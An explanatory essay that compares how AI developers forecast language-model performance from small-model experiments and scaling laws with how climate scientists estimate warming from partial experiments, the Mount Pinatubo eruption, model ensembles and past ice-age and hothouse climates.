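# Small-model extrapolation in AI and single-planet observation in climate science: which is easier to forecast?

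## What is being compared, and what counts as an experiment?

Climate scientists estimate how far the Earth will warm as carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases accumulate in the air. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, estimate how well a model will perform before they pay to train it. Both groups extrapolate from conditions they can observe to conditions nobody has observed yet, but they differ in how freely they can experiment.

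Climate scientists cannot double the carbon dioxide on a second Earth, hold everything else fixed and compare the two planets a century later, but an AI developer can train fifty small language models that differ in one setting and compare them within days. Some of the models in *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) finish training in under an hour on a single graphics processor, so training fifty of them would take about two days.

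Michalak and Platt (2026) write in *The Algorithmic Planet* that scientists still debate how strongly the Earth responds to a doubling of carbon dioxide, partly because there is no second planet. They add that carbon dioxide, cloud cover, land cover and ocean circulation have been changing together, with too few observations to follow each one. Borenstein (2019), in *Climate models are often attacked, but most of the time they're remarkably good*, quotes the Stanford climate scientist Noah Diffenbaugh as saying that "we have one planet Earth, so we can't conduct controlled experiments" on the real climate.

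People constantly alter the planet by farming, building and burning fuel. But nobody does it systematically, as an essay from the scientific publisher PLOS points out, so the results are hard to interpret. Even small questions are hard to answer. Michalak and Platt discuss contrails, the ice clouds that form behind aircraft. Satellites can photograph a contrail, but nobody can directly measure how much it warmed the Earth, because that would require observing the same sky without the plane.

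### What a controlled experiment provides

To learn what a cause does, an experimenter needs to compare a case where it is present with a control, where it is absent. The two cases should differ only in that cause, or the experimenter cannot tell which difference produced the result. Because most systems fluctuate on their own, the experimenter also has to repeat the comparison to learn how large a difference chance alone can produce.

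Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) could do all of this in *DataDecide*, which tested whether small models can show which collection of training text will produce the best larger model. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 collections of text, 14 model sizes and three random seeds. The sizes ran from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, the numbers in a model that training adjusts. A random seed fixes a model's starting values and the order in which the text arrives, so runs that differ only in their seeds show how much results vary by chance. For some collections, the standard deviation between billion-parameter runs was as high as 2 percentage points of accuracy on most tests. If a researcher trained one model on each of two such collections, a one-point difference would reveal very little about which collection was better. Repetition costs money even at this scale,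 and the team cut short the second and third runs at every size below the largest.

Varying one cause at a time lets researchers attribute an effect to that cause. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) studied the harm from training models repeatedly on the same text. They tested a suspected remedy, weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero, by comparing a standard and a strong value while keeping the other training settings constant. Under the strong value, their measure of harm from repetition fell by about 70%, and they could attribute the drop to weight decay.

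Keeping "everything else fixed" is less simple when model size varies, because a learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) that suits a small model may work badly for a large one. Magnusson and colleagues therefore used a model ladder, a family of models of increasing size trained by one recipe, with a rule that adjusts the learning rate to the model's size. Comparing two models on the ladder means comparing one recipe at two sizes, with several settings changed between them.

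A researcher who cannot afford to train models and downloads published ones loses most of this control, because published models differ in their data, training method and design all at once. A climate scientist working with the historical record is in a rather similar position. The planet has warmed by about 1.1°C since 1850, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide by Allan, Arias and colleagues drawn from the Sixth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research). Over that period, greenhouse gases were warming the planet while aerosols, tiny particles that include industrial pollution, were cooling it, and thermometers recorded only the net result.

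### Four kinds of experiment

Scientists also use "experiment" for work on something other than the whole system they care about. They may intervene on the system itself, a part of it, a smaller version or a simulation, and each leaves a different gap between the result and the forecast.

A developer can easily experiment on an existing language model by copying it and treating each copy differently. Training the model again from scratch under changed conditions is much more expensive, though the price of a run of any given size falls quickly. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that one site could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, more than 20 times a month, so a company could now repeat that training with variations. But the research group Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier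 language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the run a developer most wants to forecast, that of its newest model, is usually one it can afford only once.

Both fields can experiment on parts of the systems they study. A researcher can shine infrared light through a tube of carbon dioxide in a laboratory and measure how much the gas absorbs. An AI engineer can disable one component of a trained model and see which abilities suffer. Such measurements can be very precise, but they don't show how the rest of the system will react. For example, knowing how much infrared light carbon dioxide absorbs isn't enough to predict what clouds will do on a warmer planet.

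The two fields differ in how closely a small version resembles the full-size system. Before digital computers, meteorologists studied rotating pans of fluid as physical analogues of the atmosphere, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science* recounts. A pan of fluid can reproduce some patterns of circulation, but it has no forests, ice sheets or carbon cycle. A small language model resembles a large one much more closely, because it can have the same basic design and be trained on the same text with the same procedure. The change in size is the doubtful step, since the experimenter has to either assume that a regularity among small models continues among large ones or test whether it does.

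Climate scientists mostly experiment on simulations. *Control Earth*, an essay in Places Journal, describes the need for an Earth on which humans never appeared, and climate simulation as one way to construct it. A climate model is a computer program that calculates how air and water move and carry heat, using the laws of conservation of mass, momentum and energy. Its grid typically divides the atmosphere into cells about 100 kilometres across. Clouds form at smaller scales, so modellers replace them with a parameterization, an approximate formula that estimates their effect from the average conditions in each cell. In a model, scientists can make changes they can't make on the real Earth, such as raising greenhouse gases alone or aerosols alone, and record the pattern of change that follows.

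They can also repeat the run. The climate varies even without outside influences, for instance through slow shifts in ocean circulation. Scientists call this internal variability, and the IPCC's *Glossary* describes how they estimate it by running one model many times from different starting states, much as AI researchers change the random seed. There is only one run of the real climate. The thermometer record is short, and outside influences were changing throughout it, so scientists often estimate internal variability from long simulations that hold those influences constant. Magnusson and colleagues could measure chance variation directly in the kind of system they were studying, but climate scientists have to estimate it partly from models whose accuracy is itself in question.

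### What AI developers forecast

A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a passage. It assigns probabilities to the possible tokens, and training adjusts its parameters to make the right one more probable. Loss is the model's average error at this task, so lower is better. Developers usually measure it on text held back from training. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). It is commonly approximated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, like the largest in *DataDecide*, needs about 6 × 10^20 FLOPs. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest training run known by mid-2026, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, or about 800,000 times as much.

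The formula that links these quantities is a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives its basic form as

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where L is the loss and C the training compute. The constant L∞ is the loss floor, the part that no amount of scale removes, since no reader could always guess the next word. A and α are numbers that researchers fit to the results of actual runs. The exponent α tends to be small, and this has a large effect on costs. If it were 0.05, to take a figure for illustration, ten times the compute would remove only about 11% of the loss above the floor, and to halve that excess a developer would need about a million times the compute.

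Developers care about loss mainly as a guide to whether a model can do what users want, such as answer questions or write working programs. They measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A benchmark score is a different quantity from loss, so a forecast of loss does not by itself predict the score.

Researchers forecast how large AI models will perform because training them is expensive. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, puts the usual cost of training a large model in the tens of millions of dollars, with up to months of computing time. The leading companies spend far more. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training of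 models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. They found that final training accounted for about 12% of such spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. These figures do not separate experiments from the other items, but they suggest that experimenting is itself a major cost.

### What climate scientists forecast

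The corresponding starting point for climate is the Earth's energy balance. The Earth absorbs sunlight and gives off heat, and in a stable climate the two flows are equal. A forcing is a change to that balance from outside the climate system, measured in watts per square metre. Extra carbon dioxide is a positive forcing because it hinders the escape of heat. The surface then warms and radiates more heat until the flows balance again.

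Feedbacks complicate the return to balance. A feedback is an effect of warming that in turn increases or reduces the warming. For example, melting sea ice exposes dark water, which absorbs more sunlight and adds to the warming. According to Allan and colleagues, clouds have long been the biggest source of uncertainty in climate projections, although scientists are now more confident that cloud changes will amplify the warming overall.

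Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is the warming once the planet has returned to energy balance after a doubling of carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level. The IPCC represents the doubling as an energy imbalance that shrinks to zero as the surface warms. Suppose, in round figures, that doubling carbon dioxide imposes a forcing of 4 watts per square metre, and that each degree of warming sends an extra 1.3 watts per square metre to space after all feedbacks. The warming then stops at 4 ÷ 1.3, or about 3°C. If the feedbacks let only 0.8 watts escape per degree, it stops at 5°C; if they let 2 escape, it stops at 2°C. A modest uncertainty about feedbacks therefore produces a large uncertainty about warming, especially at the upper end. The Sixth Assessment Report gives a best estimate of 3°C and considers the range from 2°C to 5°C at least 90% likely to contain the true value.

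The climate takes a very long time to reach equilibrium because the ocean, which has absorbed about 91% of the excess energy since the 1970s, warms slowly. For forecasts of this century, scientists also use the transient climate response (TCR). This is how much the planet would have warmed after 70 years if carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year, which is enough to double it. The TCR is lower than the ECS because the ocean would still be warming at that point.

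### Forecasts with an "if"

Forecasts in both fields are usually conditional. The IPCC distinguishes a climate prediction, which estimates how the climate will actually evolve, from a climate projection, which estimates how it would respond to an assumed path of emissions or concentrations that may never occur. Just as a projection gives the warming expected from a given rise in forcing, a scaling law gives the loss expected from training a model with a given recipe and amount of compute. OpenAI used a scaling law this way to predict GPT-4's loss.

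A developer can make its forecast's condition come true because it chooses its own compute budget and recipe, but no climate scientist controls the world's emissions. Borenstein reports that some earlier modellers expected more greenhouse gas than people went on to emit, which made their temperature forecasts wrong regardless of how good their physics was. But a developer's fitted formula may no longer apply if engineers change the recipe, or if the larger model enters a regime that the small runs didn't cover. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, because different experimental regimes can have different slopes. Climate projections rest in part on physical laws that do not change with the amount of carbon dioxide, but their parameterizations may also work less well in a climate unlike the present one.

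To compare how forecastable AI and climate are, we therefore have to specify the quantity, how far ahead it is forecast, and who is forecasting it. Forecastability may differ between loss and benchmark scores, and between global temperature and local rainfall. The two fields also measure forecast distance differently. Climate scientists use years and degrees, while AI developers can use the extrapolation factor, which is the compute of the predicted run divided by that of the largest run used in the fit. A company may forecast a run a thousand times larger than its experiments and start that run the next month. But if the fit already includes the largest run in the world, a run a thousand times larger is about four years away at the recent rate of growth, and developers will probably have changed the training recipe by then.

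Climate modelling centres submit their simulations to a shared database for joint analysis, while AI companies often keep even their training compute private. Epoch AI had to infer the training compute of Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, from its benchmark scores, so an outsider cannot use that estimate to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores.

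## What do climate scientists use in place of a second Earth?

Climate scientists use several partial substitutes for a second planet. They experiment on small pieces of the climate system, study the whole Earth without being able to control it, and run computer simulations of the Earth in which they control everything.

### Experiments on parts of the climate

Gases are the easiest part to study. Physicists measure how much infrared light carbon dioxide absorbs in a laboratory tube, then calculate how much infrared energy would escape through a column of air with the present amount of the gas and with more. The difference is the basis for estimating the forcing, which scientists know much more precisely than the warming it will cause.

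Clouds are harder to study in a laboratory because a weather system won't fit in one. But a droplet usually forms on a tiny particle, and researchers can study how such particles arise. The CLOUD experiment at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, uses a sealed chamber a few metres across. Researchers fill it with very clean air, add known amounts of vapours such as sulphuric acid, and count the particles that appear. They can then repeat the run without one of the vapours.

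Scientists also fly through real clouds. Quanta Magazine's *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines* (2026) describes a 2008 flight off northern Chile. The cloud researcher Chris Bretherton saw rainbow-like colours, which require large droplets, in a cloud that looked too thin to hold them. He later concluded that the air was so clean that its vapour had condensed onto unusually few particles, which made each droplet bigger. Researchers can afford only a limited number of flights, so they also simulate small patches of cloud in great detail. A team at Google produced more than 8,000 of these simulations, covering 500 places in the Pacific across the four seasons.

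George Matheou, a physicist at the University of Connecticut, told Quanta Magazine that getting cloud cover wrong by 2 or 3% changes the predicted warming by several degrees. To check whether they have put the parts together correctly, scientists need to see how the whole planet responds to a change.

### The eruption of Mount Pinatubo

In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo, a volcano in the Philippines, released 18 to 19 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, according to *Conditional pathways-based climate attribution* (2024). About 10 million tonnes remained in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, and turned into a haze of sulphuric acid droplets. The droplets reflected sunlight, which cooled the surface. They also absorbed some of the infrared light leaving the Earth, which warmed the stratosphere and offset part of the surface cooling.

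The eruption was a natural experiment, an unplanned event that changes one influence enough to test a theory. It was large, and satellites observed it closely. Its effect on temperature took more than a year to peak, which gave scientists time to publish a forecast first.

James Hansen's group at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies used early data presented at a meeting in September 1991 to estimate that the forcing from Mount Pinatubo's eruption would be about 1.7 times that of El Chichón, a Mexican volcano that erupted in 1982. They put this estimate into the climate model they had already used to project greenhouse warming. The model was crude even then, with grid cells of 8 by 10 degrees and ocean currents that could not respond to the eruption. *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption* (Hansen, Lacis and colleagues, 1992) forecast that strong cooling would begin late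 in 1991 and peak late in 1992. The group expected the cooling to outweigh the warming from a developing El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and record warmth to return later in the decade. A news item in *Science*, *Pinatubo global cooling on target*, gives the predicted cooling as about half a degree Celsius.

This forecast was published before anyone knew the result. In June 1992 Hansen called the eruption "an acid test" of his ability to simulate the climate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *`Acid Test' of Volcano-Climate Tie*. The newspaper added that this forecast could be checked in a year or two, while forecasts of greenhouse warming would take many years to check.

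The cooling reached about 0.5°C in the autumn of 1992, according to the group's own review, *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation* (Hansen, Sato, Ruedy and colleagues, 1996). *The impact of Mount Pinatubo on world-wide temperatures* (Parker, Wilson and colleagues) also reports a surface cooling of up to 0.5°C, but in mid-1992. A chapter in *FIRE and MUD*, a US Geological Survey book on the eruption, puts the cooling at perhaps 0.4°C over large parts of the Earth.

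The forecast also had some errors. Hansen's group predicted slightly too much surface cooling on average. They missed two mild northern winters, in early 1992 and early 1993, which were about 0.4°C warmer than in the model, with the extra warmth over Asia and North America. Parker and colleagues attribute those winters to changes in atmospheric circulation that the model did not fully reproduce. The simulated stratosphere also returned to normal too soon. The group had assumed that the droplets would shrink within six months, as they had at one measuring site after El Chichón, but Pinatubo's droplets grew for about a year.

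There was a more awkward discrepancy in the forcing itself. Between 40°N and 40°S, the model's energy deficit added up to 4.1 watt-years per square metre by the end of 1992, while satellites had measured 2.1. Better data on the droplets and a better calculation of their effects reduced the model's figure only to 3.4. If the satellites were right, the model had produced roughly the right cooling from too large a forcing, which would mean it responded too weakly. The 1996 review left the matter open because nobody had yet established how accurate the satellite figure was.

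### Switching off a feedback

Even a successful forecast of the cooling does not show which processes produced it. Soden, Wetherald and colleagues (2002), in *Global Cooling After the Eruption of Mount Pinatubo*, used the eruption to test one of them. Warm air can hold more water vapour than cold air, and water vapour is a greenhouse gas. In climate models, warming therefore adds water vapour, which causes further warming, and this feedback roughly doubles the response to greenhouse gases. After an eruption the feedback should run in reverse, with the cooler air drying out and trapping less heat.

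The team ran three pairs of simulations, each covering five years from January 1991. Only one simulation in each pair included the Pinatubo haze, so the difference between the two was the effect of the eruption. They first checked the forcing, and this time the model closely matched satellite measurements of both absorbed sunlight and emitted heat. They then checked the drying. Satellites had recorded a fall of about 3% in atmospheric water vapour at the time of greatest cooling, and the model produced nearly the same fall.

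Next they repeated all the runs after removing the effect of changes in water vapour on infrared light, which disabled the feedback. They compared the average cooling of the lower atmosphere from June 1991 to December 1995:

| | Average cooling |
|---|---|
| Satellite observations | 0.30°C |
| Model with water-vapour feedback | 0.31°C |
| Model without water-vapour feedback | 0.19°C |

The real planet cooled about 60% more than the simulated planet without the feedback. Soden and colleagues acknowledged that some other process, such as a change in clouds, could have supplied the extra cooling. But satellites had observed the drying directly, so anyone proposing another explanation would also have to explain why the drying had so little effect. The test therefore supported one important feedback, but it gave little information about clouds, the most uncertain feedback, because the model's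 clouds were fixed and could not react to the eruption.

### From a brief cooling to a long warming

It would be convenient if scientists could read the equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) directly from the cooling after an eruption. They can't, mainly because the ocean responds too slowly. Gregory, Andrews and colleagues (2016), in *Small global-mean cooling due to volcanic radiative forcing*, explain this with a model that consists of one equation:

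C · dT/dt = F − (α + γ) · T

Here T is the change in surface temperature and F is the forcing. α is the extra heat lost to space per degree of warming, after all feedbacks, and γ is the heat that goes into the deep ocean per degree. C is the heat capacity of the upper ocean, equivalent to that of some tens of metres of water. When the forcing grows slowly over decades, the upper ocean keeps up and the temperature change is close to F ÷ (α + γ). When the forcing appears suddenly, the temperature change approaches that value with a time constant of about four years. If the forcing lasts only one year, the temperature change reaches about a fifth of that value. This is the main reason volcanic cooling is about a fifth of what the rule for slow warming implies, both in full climate models and in the historical record.

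The same equation shows why an eruption reveals so little about ECS. Suppose two planets have the same ocean, with C = 8 and γ = 0.7, but α is 0.8 on the first, giving an ECS of 5°C, and 2 on the second, giving an ECS of 2°C. If the energy reaching each planet falls by 3.5 watts per square metre for one year, the first cools by 0.40°C and the second by 0.37°C. The 1996 review estimated that natural fluctuations made the average cooling after five large eruptions uncertain by 0.05 to 0.1°C, which is more than the 0.03°C difference between these two planets.

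The more sensitive planet would take longer to recover, with a time constant of about five years rather than three. This is partly why Soden and colleagues, who averaged over four and a half years and changed only one feedback, could see a difference. But the IPCC (2007) noted that such slow recoveries are hard to distinguish from the climate's background noise. Boer, Stowasser and Hamilton (2006), in *Inferring climate sensitivity from volcanic events*, applied the same volcano-like forcing to two full climate models with different sensitivities and got very similar temperature changes.

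Researchers have drawn very different conclusions from the eruption of Mount Pinatubo. Douglass and Knox, in *Climate Forcing by the Volcanic Eruption of Mount Pinatubo*, inferred a sensitivity of 0.18°C per watt per square metre, or about 0.7°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Critics objected that this implies that the actual cooling exceeded the cooling at equilibrium, which is hard to explain physically. The IPCC cites another analysis of the eruption, with a best estimate of 3.0°C for a doubling and an upper limit of 5.2°C.

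### Experiments on simulated Earths

In a climate model, scientists can make a forcing last as long as they need. They usually start with a control run, in which the composition of the air stays constant for centuries, then branch off new runs and change one thing in them. In one standard experiment, which defines the transient climate response, carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year. In another, carbon dioxide is quadrupled on the first day and stays at that level.

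Modellers can simulate a sudden jump in carbon dioxide to see how the response unfolds over time, though no real climate will experience one. If responses are proportional to forcings, a researcher can treat any history of forcing as a series of small jumps and add up their effects. Modellers can also test whether cooling mirrors warming. A post from GFDL, a US government climate laboratory, compares runs in which carbon dioxide suddenly doubled with runs in which it halved. The two responses were almost mirror images over the first 20 years, so when researchers use volcanoes to learn about warming, the short duration of the forcing is a bigger obstacle than the fact that it cools the planet.

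An ensemble is a set of climate model runs that differ only in their starting states. Each run has its own sequence of El Niños and cold winters, so the average of the runs estimates the effect of the forcing, and the spread around it shows how much chance contributes. Long, Olivarez, Rustagi and colleagues ran two ensembles, one with the Pinatubo haze and one without, and the second is about as close as anyone can get to an Earth on which the volcano never erupted.

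Ensembles have also exposed a mistaken inference from Pinatubo. In 2010, researchers compared 23 runs from nine climate models and found that the strength of a model's response to the eruption was related to its ECS. They used the observed response to estimate an ECS between 1.7°C and 4.1°C, and the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report later drew on their result. *The Climate Response to the Mt. Pinatubo Eruption* (Pauling, Bitz and Armour, 2023) repeated the analysis with 543 runs from 16 newer models and found no such relationship. When the researchers drew 23 runs at random from nine of these models, the strength of the relationship varied so much that the earlier result could easily have been luck. Runs of a single model differed from one another about as much as the models differed from each other. Averaging 16 independent runs reduces chance variation to a quarter of that in a single run,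 but nobody can do this for the real climate because there is only one observed history.

Another kind of ensemble, the perturbed-parameter experiment, runs many versions of one model with different plausible values for numbers that nobody knows exactly, such as how readily outside air mixes into a storm cloud. In 2005, David Stainforth and colleagues did this with thousands of runs on volunteers' home computers. They reported versions that simulated the present climate about as realistically as other leading models but had sensitivities ranging from below 2°C to above 11°C. Simulating today's climate well therefore does not guarantee a good forecast of warming.

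### Simple models and small models

As climate models become more detailed, they become harder to understand. The climate theorist Isaac Held argued in a 2005 essay, *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling*, that scientists should study a hierarchy of models, from simple ones to the most comprehensive. If a behaviour appears in a complex model, they can look for the simplest model that still shows it and work out the cause there. Held compared this to biology, where researchers learn about humans by studying bacteria, fruit flies and mice. The hierarchy in biology is a product of evolution, but climate scientists have to build their own and agree on which simple models deserve sustained study.

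Gregory and colleagues used such a hierarchy to study cooling from volcanic eruptions. The simplest model, which had no heat capacity, gave about 2°C of cooling for the largest eruptions since 1860. A method that included the ocean's slow response gave about 0.6°C, and HadCM3, a full climate model from the UK's Met Office, gave at most 0.3°C. The drop from 2°C to 0.6°C showed that the ocean was the main cause of the discrepancy between the simplest model and HadCM3. They traced the remaining gap to two smaller causes. Clouds in the full model adjusted quickly to the volcanic haze and weakened its forcing by about 30%, and the planet responded less to each watt of volcanic forcing than to each watt from carbon dioxide.

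A simple climate model, however, differs in kind from a small language model. The one-equation model above omits clouds, winds and seasons by design. Researchers obtain its numbers by fitting it to full climate models, so it cannot reveal a feedback that those models lack. A small language model is a complete working system, so researchers can measure its loss rather than assume it. In Held's comparison, it is closer to the fruit fly than to the equation. Researchers can also extend a scaling law from small language models to large ones. Climate scientists have no such curve to extend to the real planet, because no variable comparable to compute connects the one-equation model to HadCM3.

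The closest equivalent to an AI model's size in climate modelling is the fineness of the grid. Over six decades, modellers have shrunk grid cells from thousands of kilometres across to about three kilometres in a model that the US Department of Energy ran in 2022. A coarse model still covers the whole Earth, but it has to use parameterizations to approximate whatever is too small for its grid. Even three kilometres is too coarse for low clouds. The climate physicist Tapio Schneider told Quanta Magazine that resolving them would take something like 100 billion times the available computing power. Climate modellers therefore can't run the finest simulation to check the coarser ones, whereas an AI developer who trains the large model soon finds out whether the extrapolation from small ones was right.

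### Tuning and compensating errors

The parameterizations contain uncertain numbers, so modellers tune them, adjusting the numbers until the output matches chosen observations, such as the balance between absorbed sunlight and emitted heat. Tuning is unavoidable because each formula needs some value, but the observations used for it can no longer serve as an independent test. The data are also too sparse to settle every choice, and Matheou says modellers "have to guess a little bit".

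The most serious worry is that climate models with quite different sensitivities all reproduced twentieth-century warming well. Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, found that they could do so because the more sensitive models tended to have smaller total human-caused forcing. That forcing differed by a factor of two between models. Much of the difference came from aerosols, whose forcing varied by a factor of three.

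As a simplified example, suppose greenhouse gases have added 3 watts per square metre in two models. In the first, aerosols remove 1.8 watts, leaving 1.2, and the planet warms by two-thirds of a degree per watt. In the second, aerosols remove only 0.6 watts, leaving 2.4, and the planet warms by one-third of a degree per watt. Both models produce 0.8°C of past warming, so they match the temperature record equally well. But if greenhouse gases add another 3 watts and aerosols stay unchanged, the first model warms by a further 2°C and the second by 1°C.

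Critics suspected that some modelling groups had, knowingly or not, selected aerosol forcings that suited their models. One of modellers' two main replies is that many groups did not tune to the twentieth century at all. Thorsten Mauritsen and colleagues at Germany's Max Planck Institute for Meteorology wrote in 2012 that they could run the full historical simulation only after they had frozen their model. This rules out direct tuning in their case, but modellers know roughly how much the Earth has warmed, and that knowledge can influence choices they make before the model is frozen. Mauritsen's institute did tune a later version to the historical warming by reducing the model's sensitivity, and said so openly.

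The other reply is that studies of whether humans caused the warming do not assume that a model's response is the right size (IPCC, 2007). Researchers use the model to calculate the pattern that each forcing produces across the globe and over time. They then scale each pattern up or down until the combination best fits the observations. If a model is twice as sensitive as the real climate, the fit roughly halves its greenhouse pattern. The conclusion that greenhouse gases have warmed the planet therefore holds despite the errors Kiehl described, as long as the patterns are right. But this doesn't settle how much warming the next doubling of carbon dioxide will cause, since the fit depends on separating greenhouse warming from aerosol cooling.

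To narrow that range, scientists need evidence that wasn't used in the tuning, such as the climate of the last ice age or independent measurements of what aerosols do. Some recent evidence comes from ships, whose exhaust particles increase the number of droplets in low clouds and so make the clouds brighter. After an international rule reduced ships' sulphur emissions by about 80% in 2020, the effect on clouds along a shipping lane in the southeast Atlantic became too small to detect. In late 2023, attacks by the Houthi militia in Yemen drove ships away from the Red Sea and around southern Africa, which brought far more traffic under the same clouds.

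Diamond and Boss (2025), in *Conflict-induced ship traffic disruptions constrain cloud sensitivity to stricter marine pollution regulations*, used this accident to measure how much less the new fuel affects clouds. They used nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that hardly depends on the fuel's sulphur content, to estimate how much fuel the ships had burned. For the same amount of fuel, the increase in droplets was 66% smaller in 2024 than in 2019, with an uncertainty range of 25% to 88%. Each year's figure came from only two months of data. The effect on the planet's energy balance is even harder to observe. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Radiative forcing from the 2020 shipping fuel regulation*, estimate that the rule added about 0.07 watts per square metre, nearly fifty times less than Pinatubo's peak forcing, and conclude that natural variation in clouds makes such a change hard to detect.

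## What can past climates show that a century of thermometers cannot?

Climate models with very different sensitivities can all reproduce the modest warming since 1850, but past climates differed from the present by much more. At the Last Glacial Maximum, the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, ice sheets covered much of North America and northern Europe, and the planet was about 6°C colder than just before industrialization. In the Early Eocene, about 50 million years ago, the planet was about 14°C warmer, according to *Simulation of the Eocene hothouse climate using CESM2* (Zhu, 2023).

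These past climates are the closest thing scientists have to repeat experiments on the planet. Scientists didn't control the conditions, and several changed together, but the forcings were large and lasted for thousands of years, so the ocean had time to adjust. The forcing from a volcanic eruption is so brief that it would cool a planet with an equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) of 5°C only slightly more than one with an ECS of 2°C. Under the ice age forcing of about 8.5 watts per square metre, the more sensitive planet would eventually cool by about 11°C and the less sensitive one by about 4°C.

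Past climates also lie outside the range of conditions that modellers use for tuning. *Modeling Past Hothouse Climates as a Means for Assessing Earth System Models* (Zhu, Poulsen and Otto-Bliesner, 2024) quotes John Kutzbach, a pioneer of the field, who said that the "moment of truth" for climate forecasts is decades away, whereas scientists who simulate the past already know the right answer. But knowing the answer is also a weakness. James Hansen's group published a forecast of Pinatubo's effect on the climate before the result was known, and nobody can do the same for the ice age.

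### How scientists infer a past temperature

Nobody measured the temperature 21,000 years ago, so researchers estimate it from proxies, which are physical or chemical traces that depend on temperature. Many come from foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures whose shells pile up in seafloor mud. Shells that grow in warmer water contain more magnesium relative to calcium. Researchers measure this ratio in shells that grew at known temperatures, fit a curve, and use it to estimate past temperatures from fossil shells in a dated layer of mud.

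The method can give the wrong temperature if the chemistry of seawater has changed. It can also make the ancient sea surface look too cool if a shell has recrystallized in cold water on the sea floor. Early measurements of oxygen isotopes in shells suggested that the tropical seas of the Eocene were no warmer than today's, and climate models could not reproduce cool tropics together with very warm poles. Better-preserved shells and additional proxies later raised the estimate for the tropics to 33–37°C. Zhu and colleagues conclude that errors in the data explain part of the mismatch, so a disagreement between a model and the proxies does not always mean the model is wrong.

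Researchers also have to turn scattered local readings into a global average. One method, data assimilation, starts with a set of climate simulations and adjusts them towards the proxies, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller estimated error. Where proxies are sparse, as in much of the Southern Hemisphere, the result depends more on the simulations. In 2020 Jessica Tierney and colleagues used proxies for sea-surface temperature to estimate that the ice-age planet was 5.6°C colder, with a 95% range of 4.4°C to 6.8°C.

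A very different proxy, the abundance of inert gases in ancient air, also indicates a large cooling. These gases dissolve more easily in cold water, so their abundance in the air depends on the temperature of the whole ocean. Seltzer, Davidson and colleagues (2024), in *Global ocean cooling of 2.3°C during the last glacial maximum*, used this to estimate that the ocean was on average 2.27°C colder, give or take 0.46°C. This average includes the deep ocean, which is already close to freezing and so can cool less than the surface.

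### How modellers simulate an ice age

To simulate the Last Glacial Maximum, modellers keep the climate model's equations and change the conditions. They lower carbon dioxide to 190 parts per million, from about 285 before industrialization, and reduce methane and nitrous oxide as well. They add the ice sheets, which are bright and kilometres high, redraw the coastlines for a sea level about 120 metres lower, and set the Earth's orbit to what it was at the time. Then they run the model for centuries and compare the result with a pre-industrial run.

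Modellers can check the result against proxies only if they have the forcing right. They know past greenhouse gas levels well because bubbles in polar ice contain air from the time. They know much less about dust and vegetation, and often leave both at their pre-industrial state.

### The case of CESM2

The sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model (CESM), a leading American climate model based at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), rose from about 4°C or less in earlier versions to 5.3°C in version 2 (CESM2). Other modelling groups saw similar increases. Ten of 27 new models had sensitivities above 4.5°C, according to NCAR's *Simulation of past climate shows recent models may be too sensitive* (2020).

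The increase in CESM2's sensitivity came largely from changes that made its clouds more realistic. Many clouds over the Southern Ocean consist of water that stays liquid below 0°C, and the previous version had turned too much of this water to ice. As the air warms, liquid droplets replace ice in clouds and reflect more sunlight, which offsets part of the warming. A model that starts with less cloud ice has less of this offset and warms more. CESM2 also reproduced twentieth-century warming, so its developers could not dismiss the high sensitivity as an obvious mistake.

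The first warning about CESM2 came from the Early Eocene. Fossils show that rainforests grew in the tropics then, but the model produced tropical land temperatures above 55°C, too hot for photosynthesis. Its global average temperature was at least 6°C above the geological estimates. The previous version, with a sensitivity of 4.2°C, simulated the period well. But the Eocene is far older than any ice core, so its carbon dioxide level must be estimated indirectly. Estimates from the chemistry of marine fossils run from 1,170 to 2,490 parts per million, or about two to three doublings of the pre-industrial level. That uncertainty alone could change the expected warming by 4 or 5°C.

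The ice age was a better test because its carbon dioxide is well known. In *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model* (2021), Jiang Zhu and colleagues ran CESM2 under ice-age conditions for 500 model years (NCAR's *CESM2 Last Glacial Maximum Simulation* describes the set-up). The simulated planet cooled by more than 11°C, about 5°C more than the proxies indicate. Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that much of the excess cooling disappeared when Zhu's team replaced CESM2's atmosphere with the older version's. The team concluded that CESM2 probably projects too much future warming.

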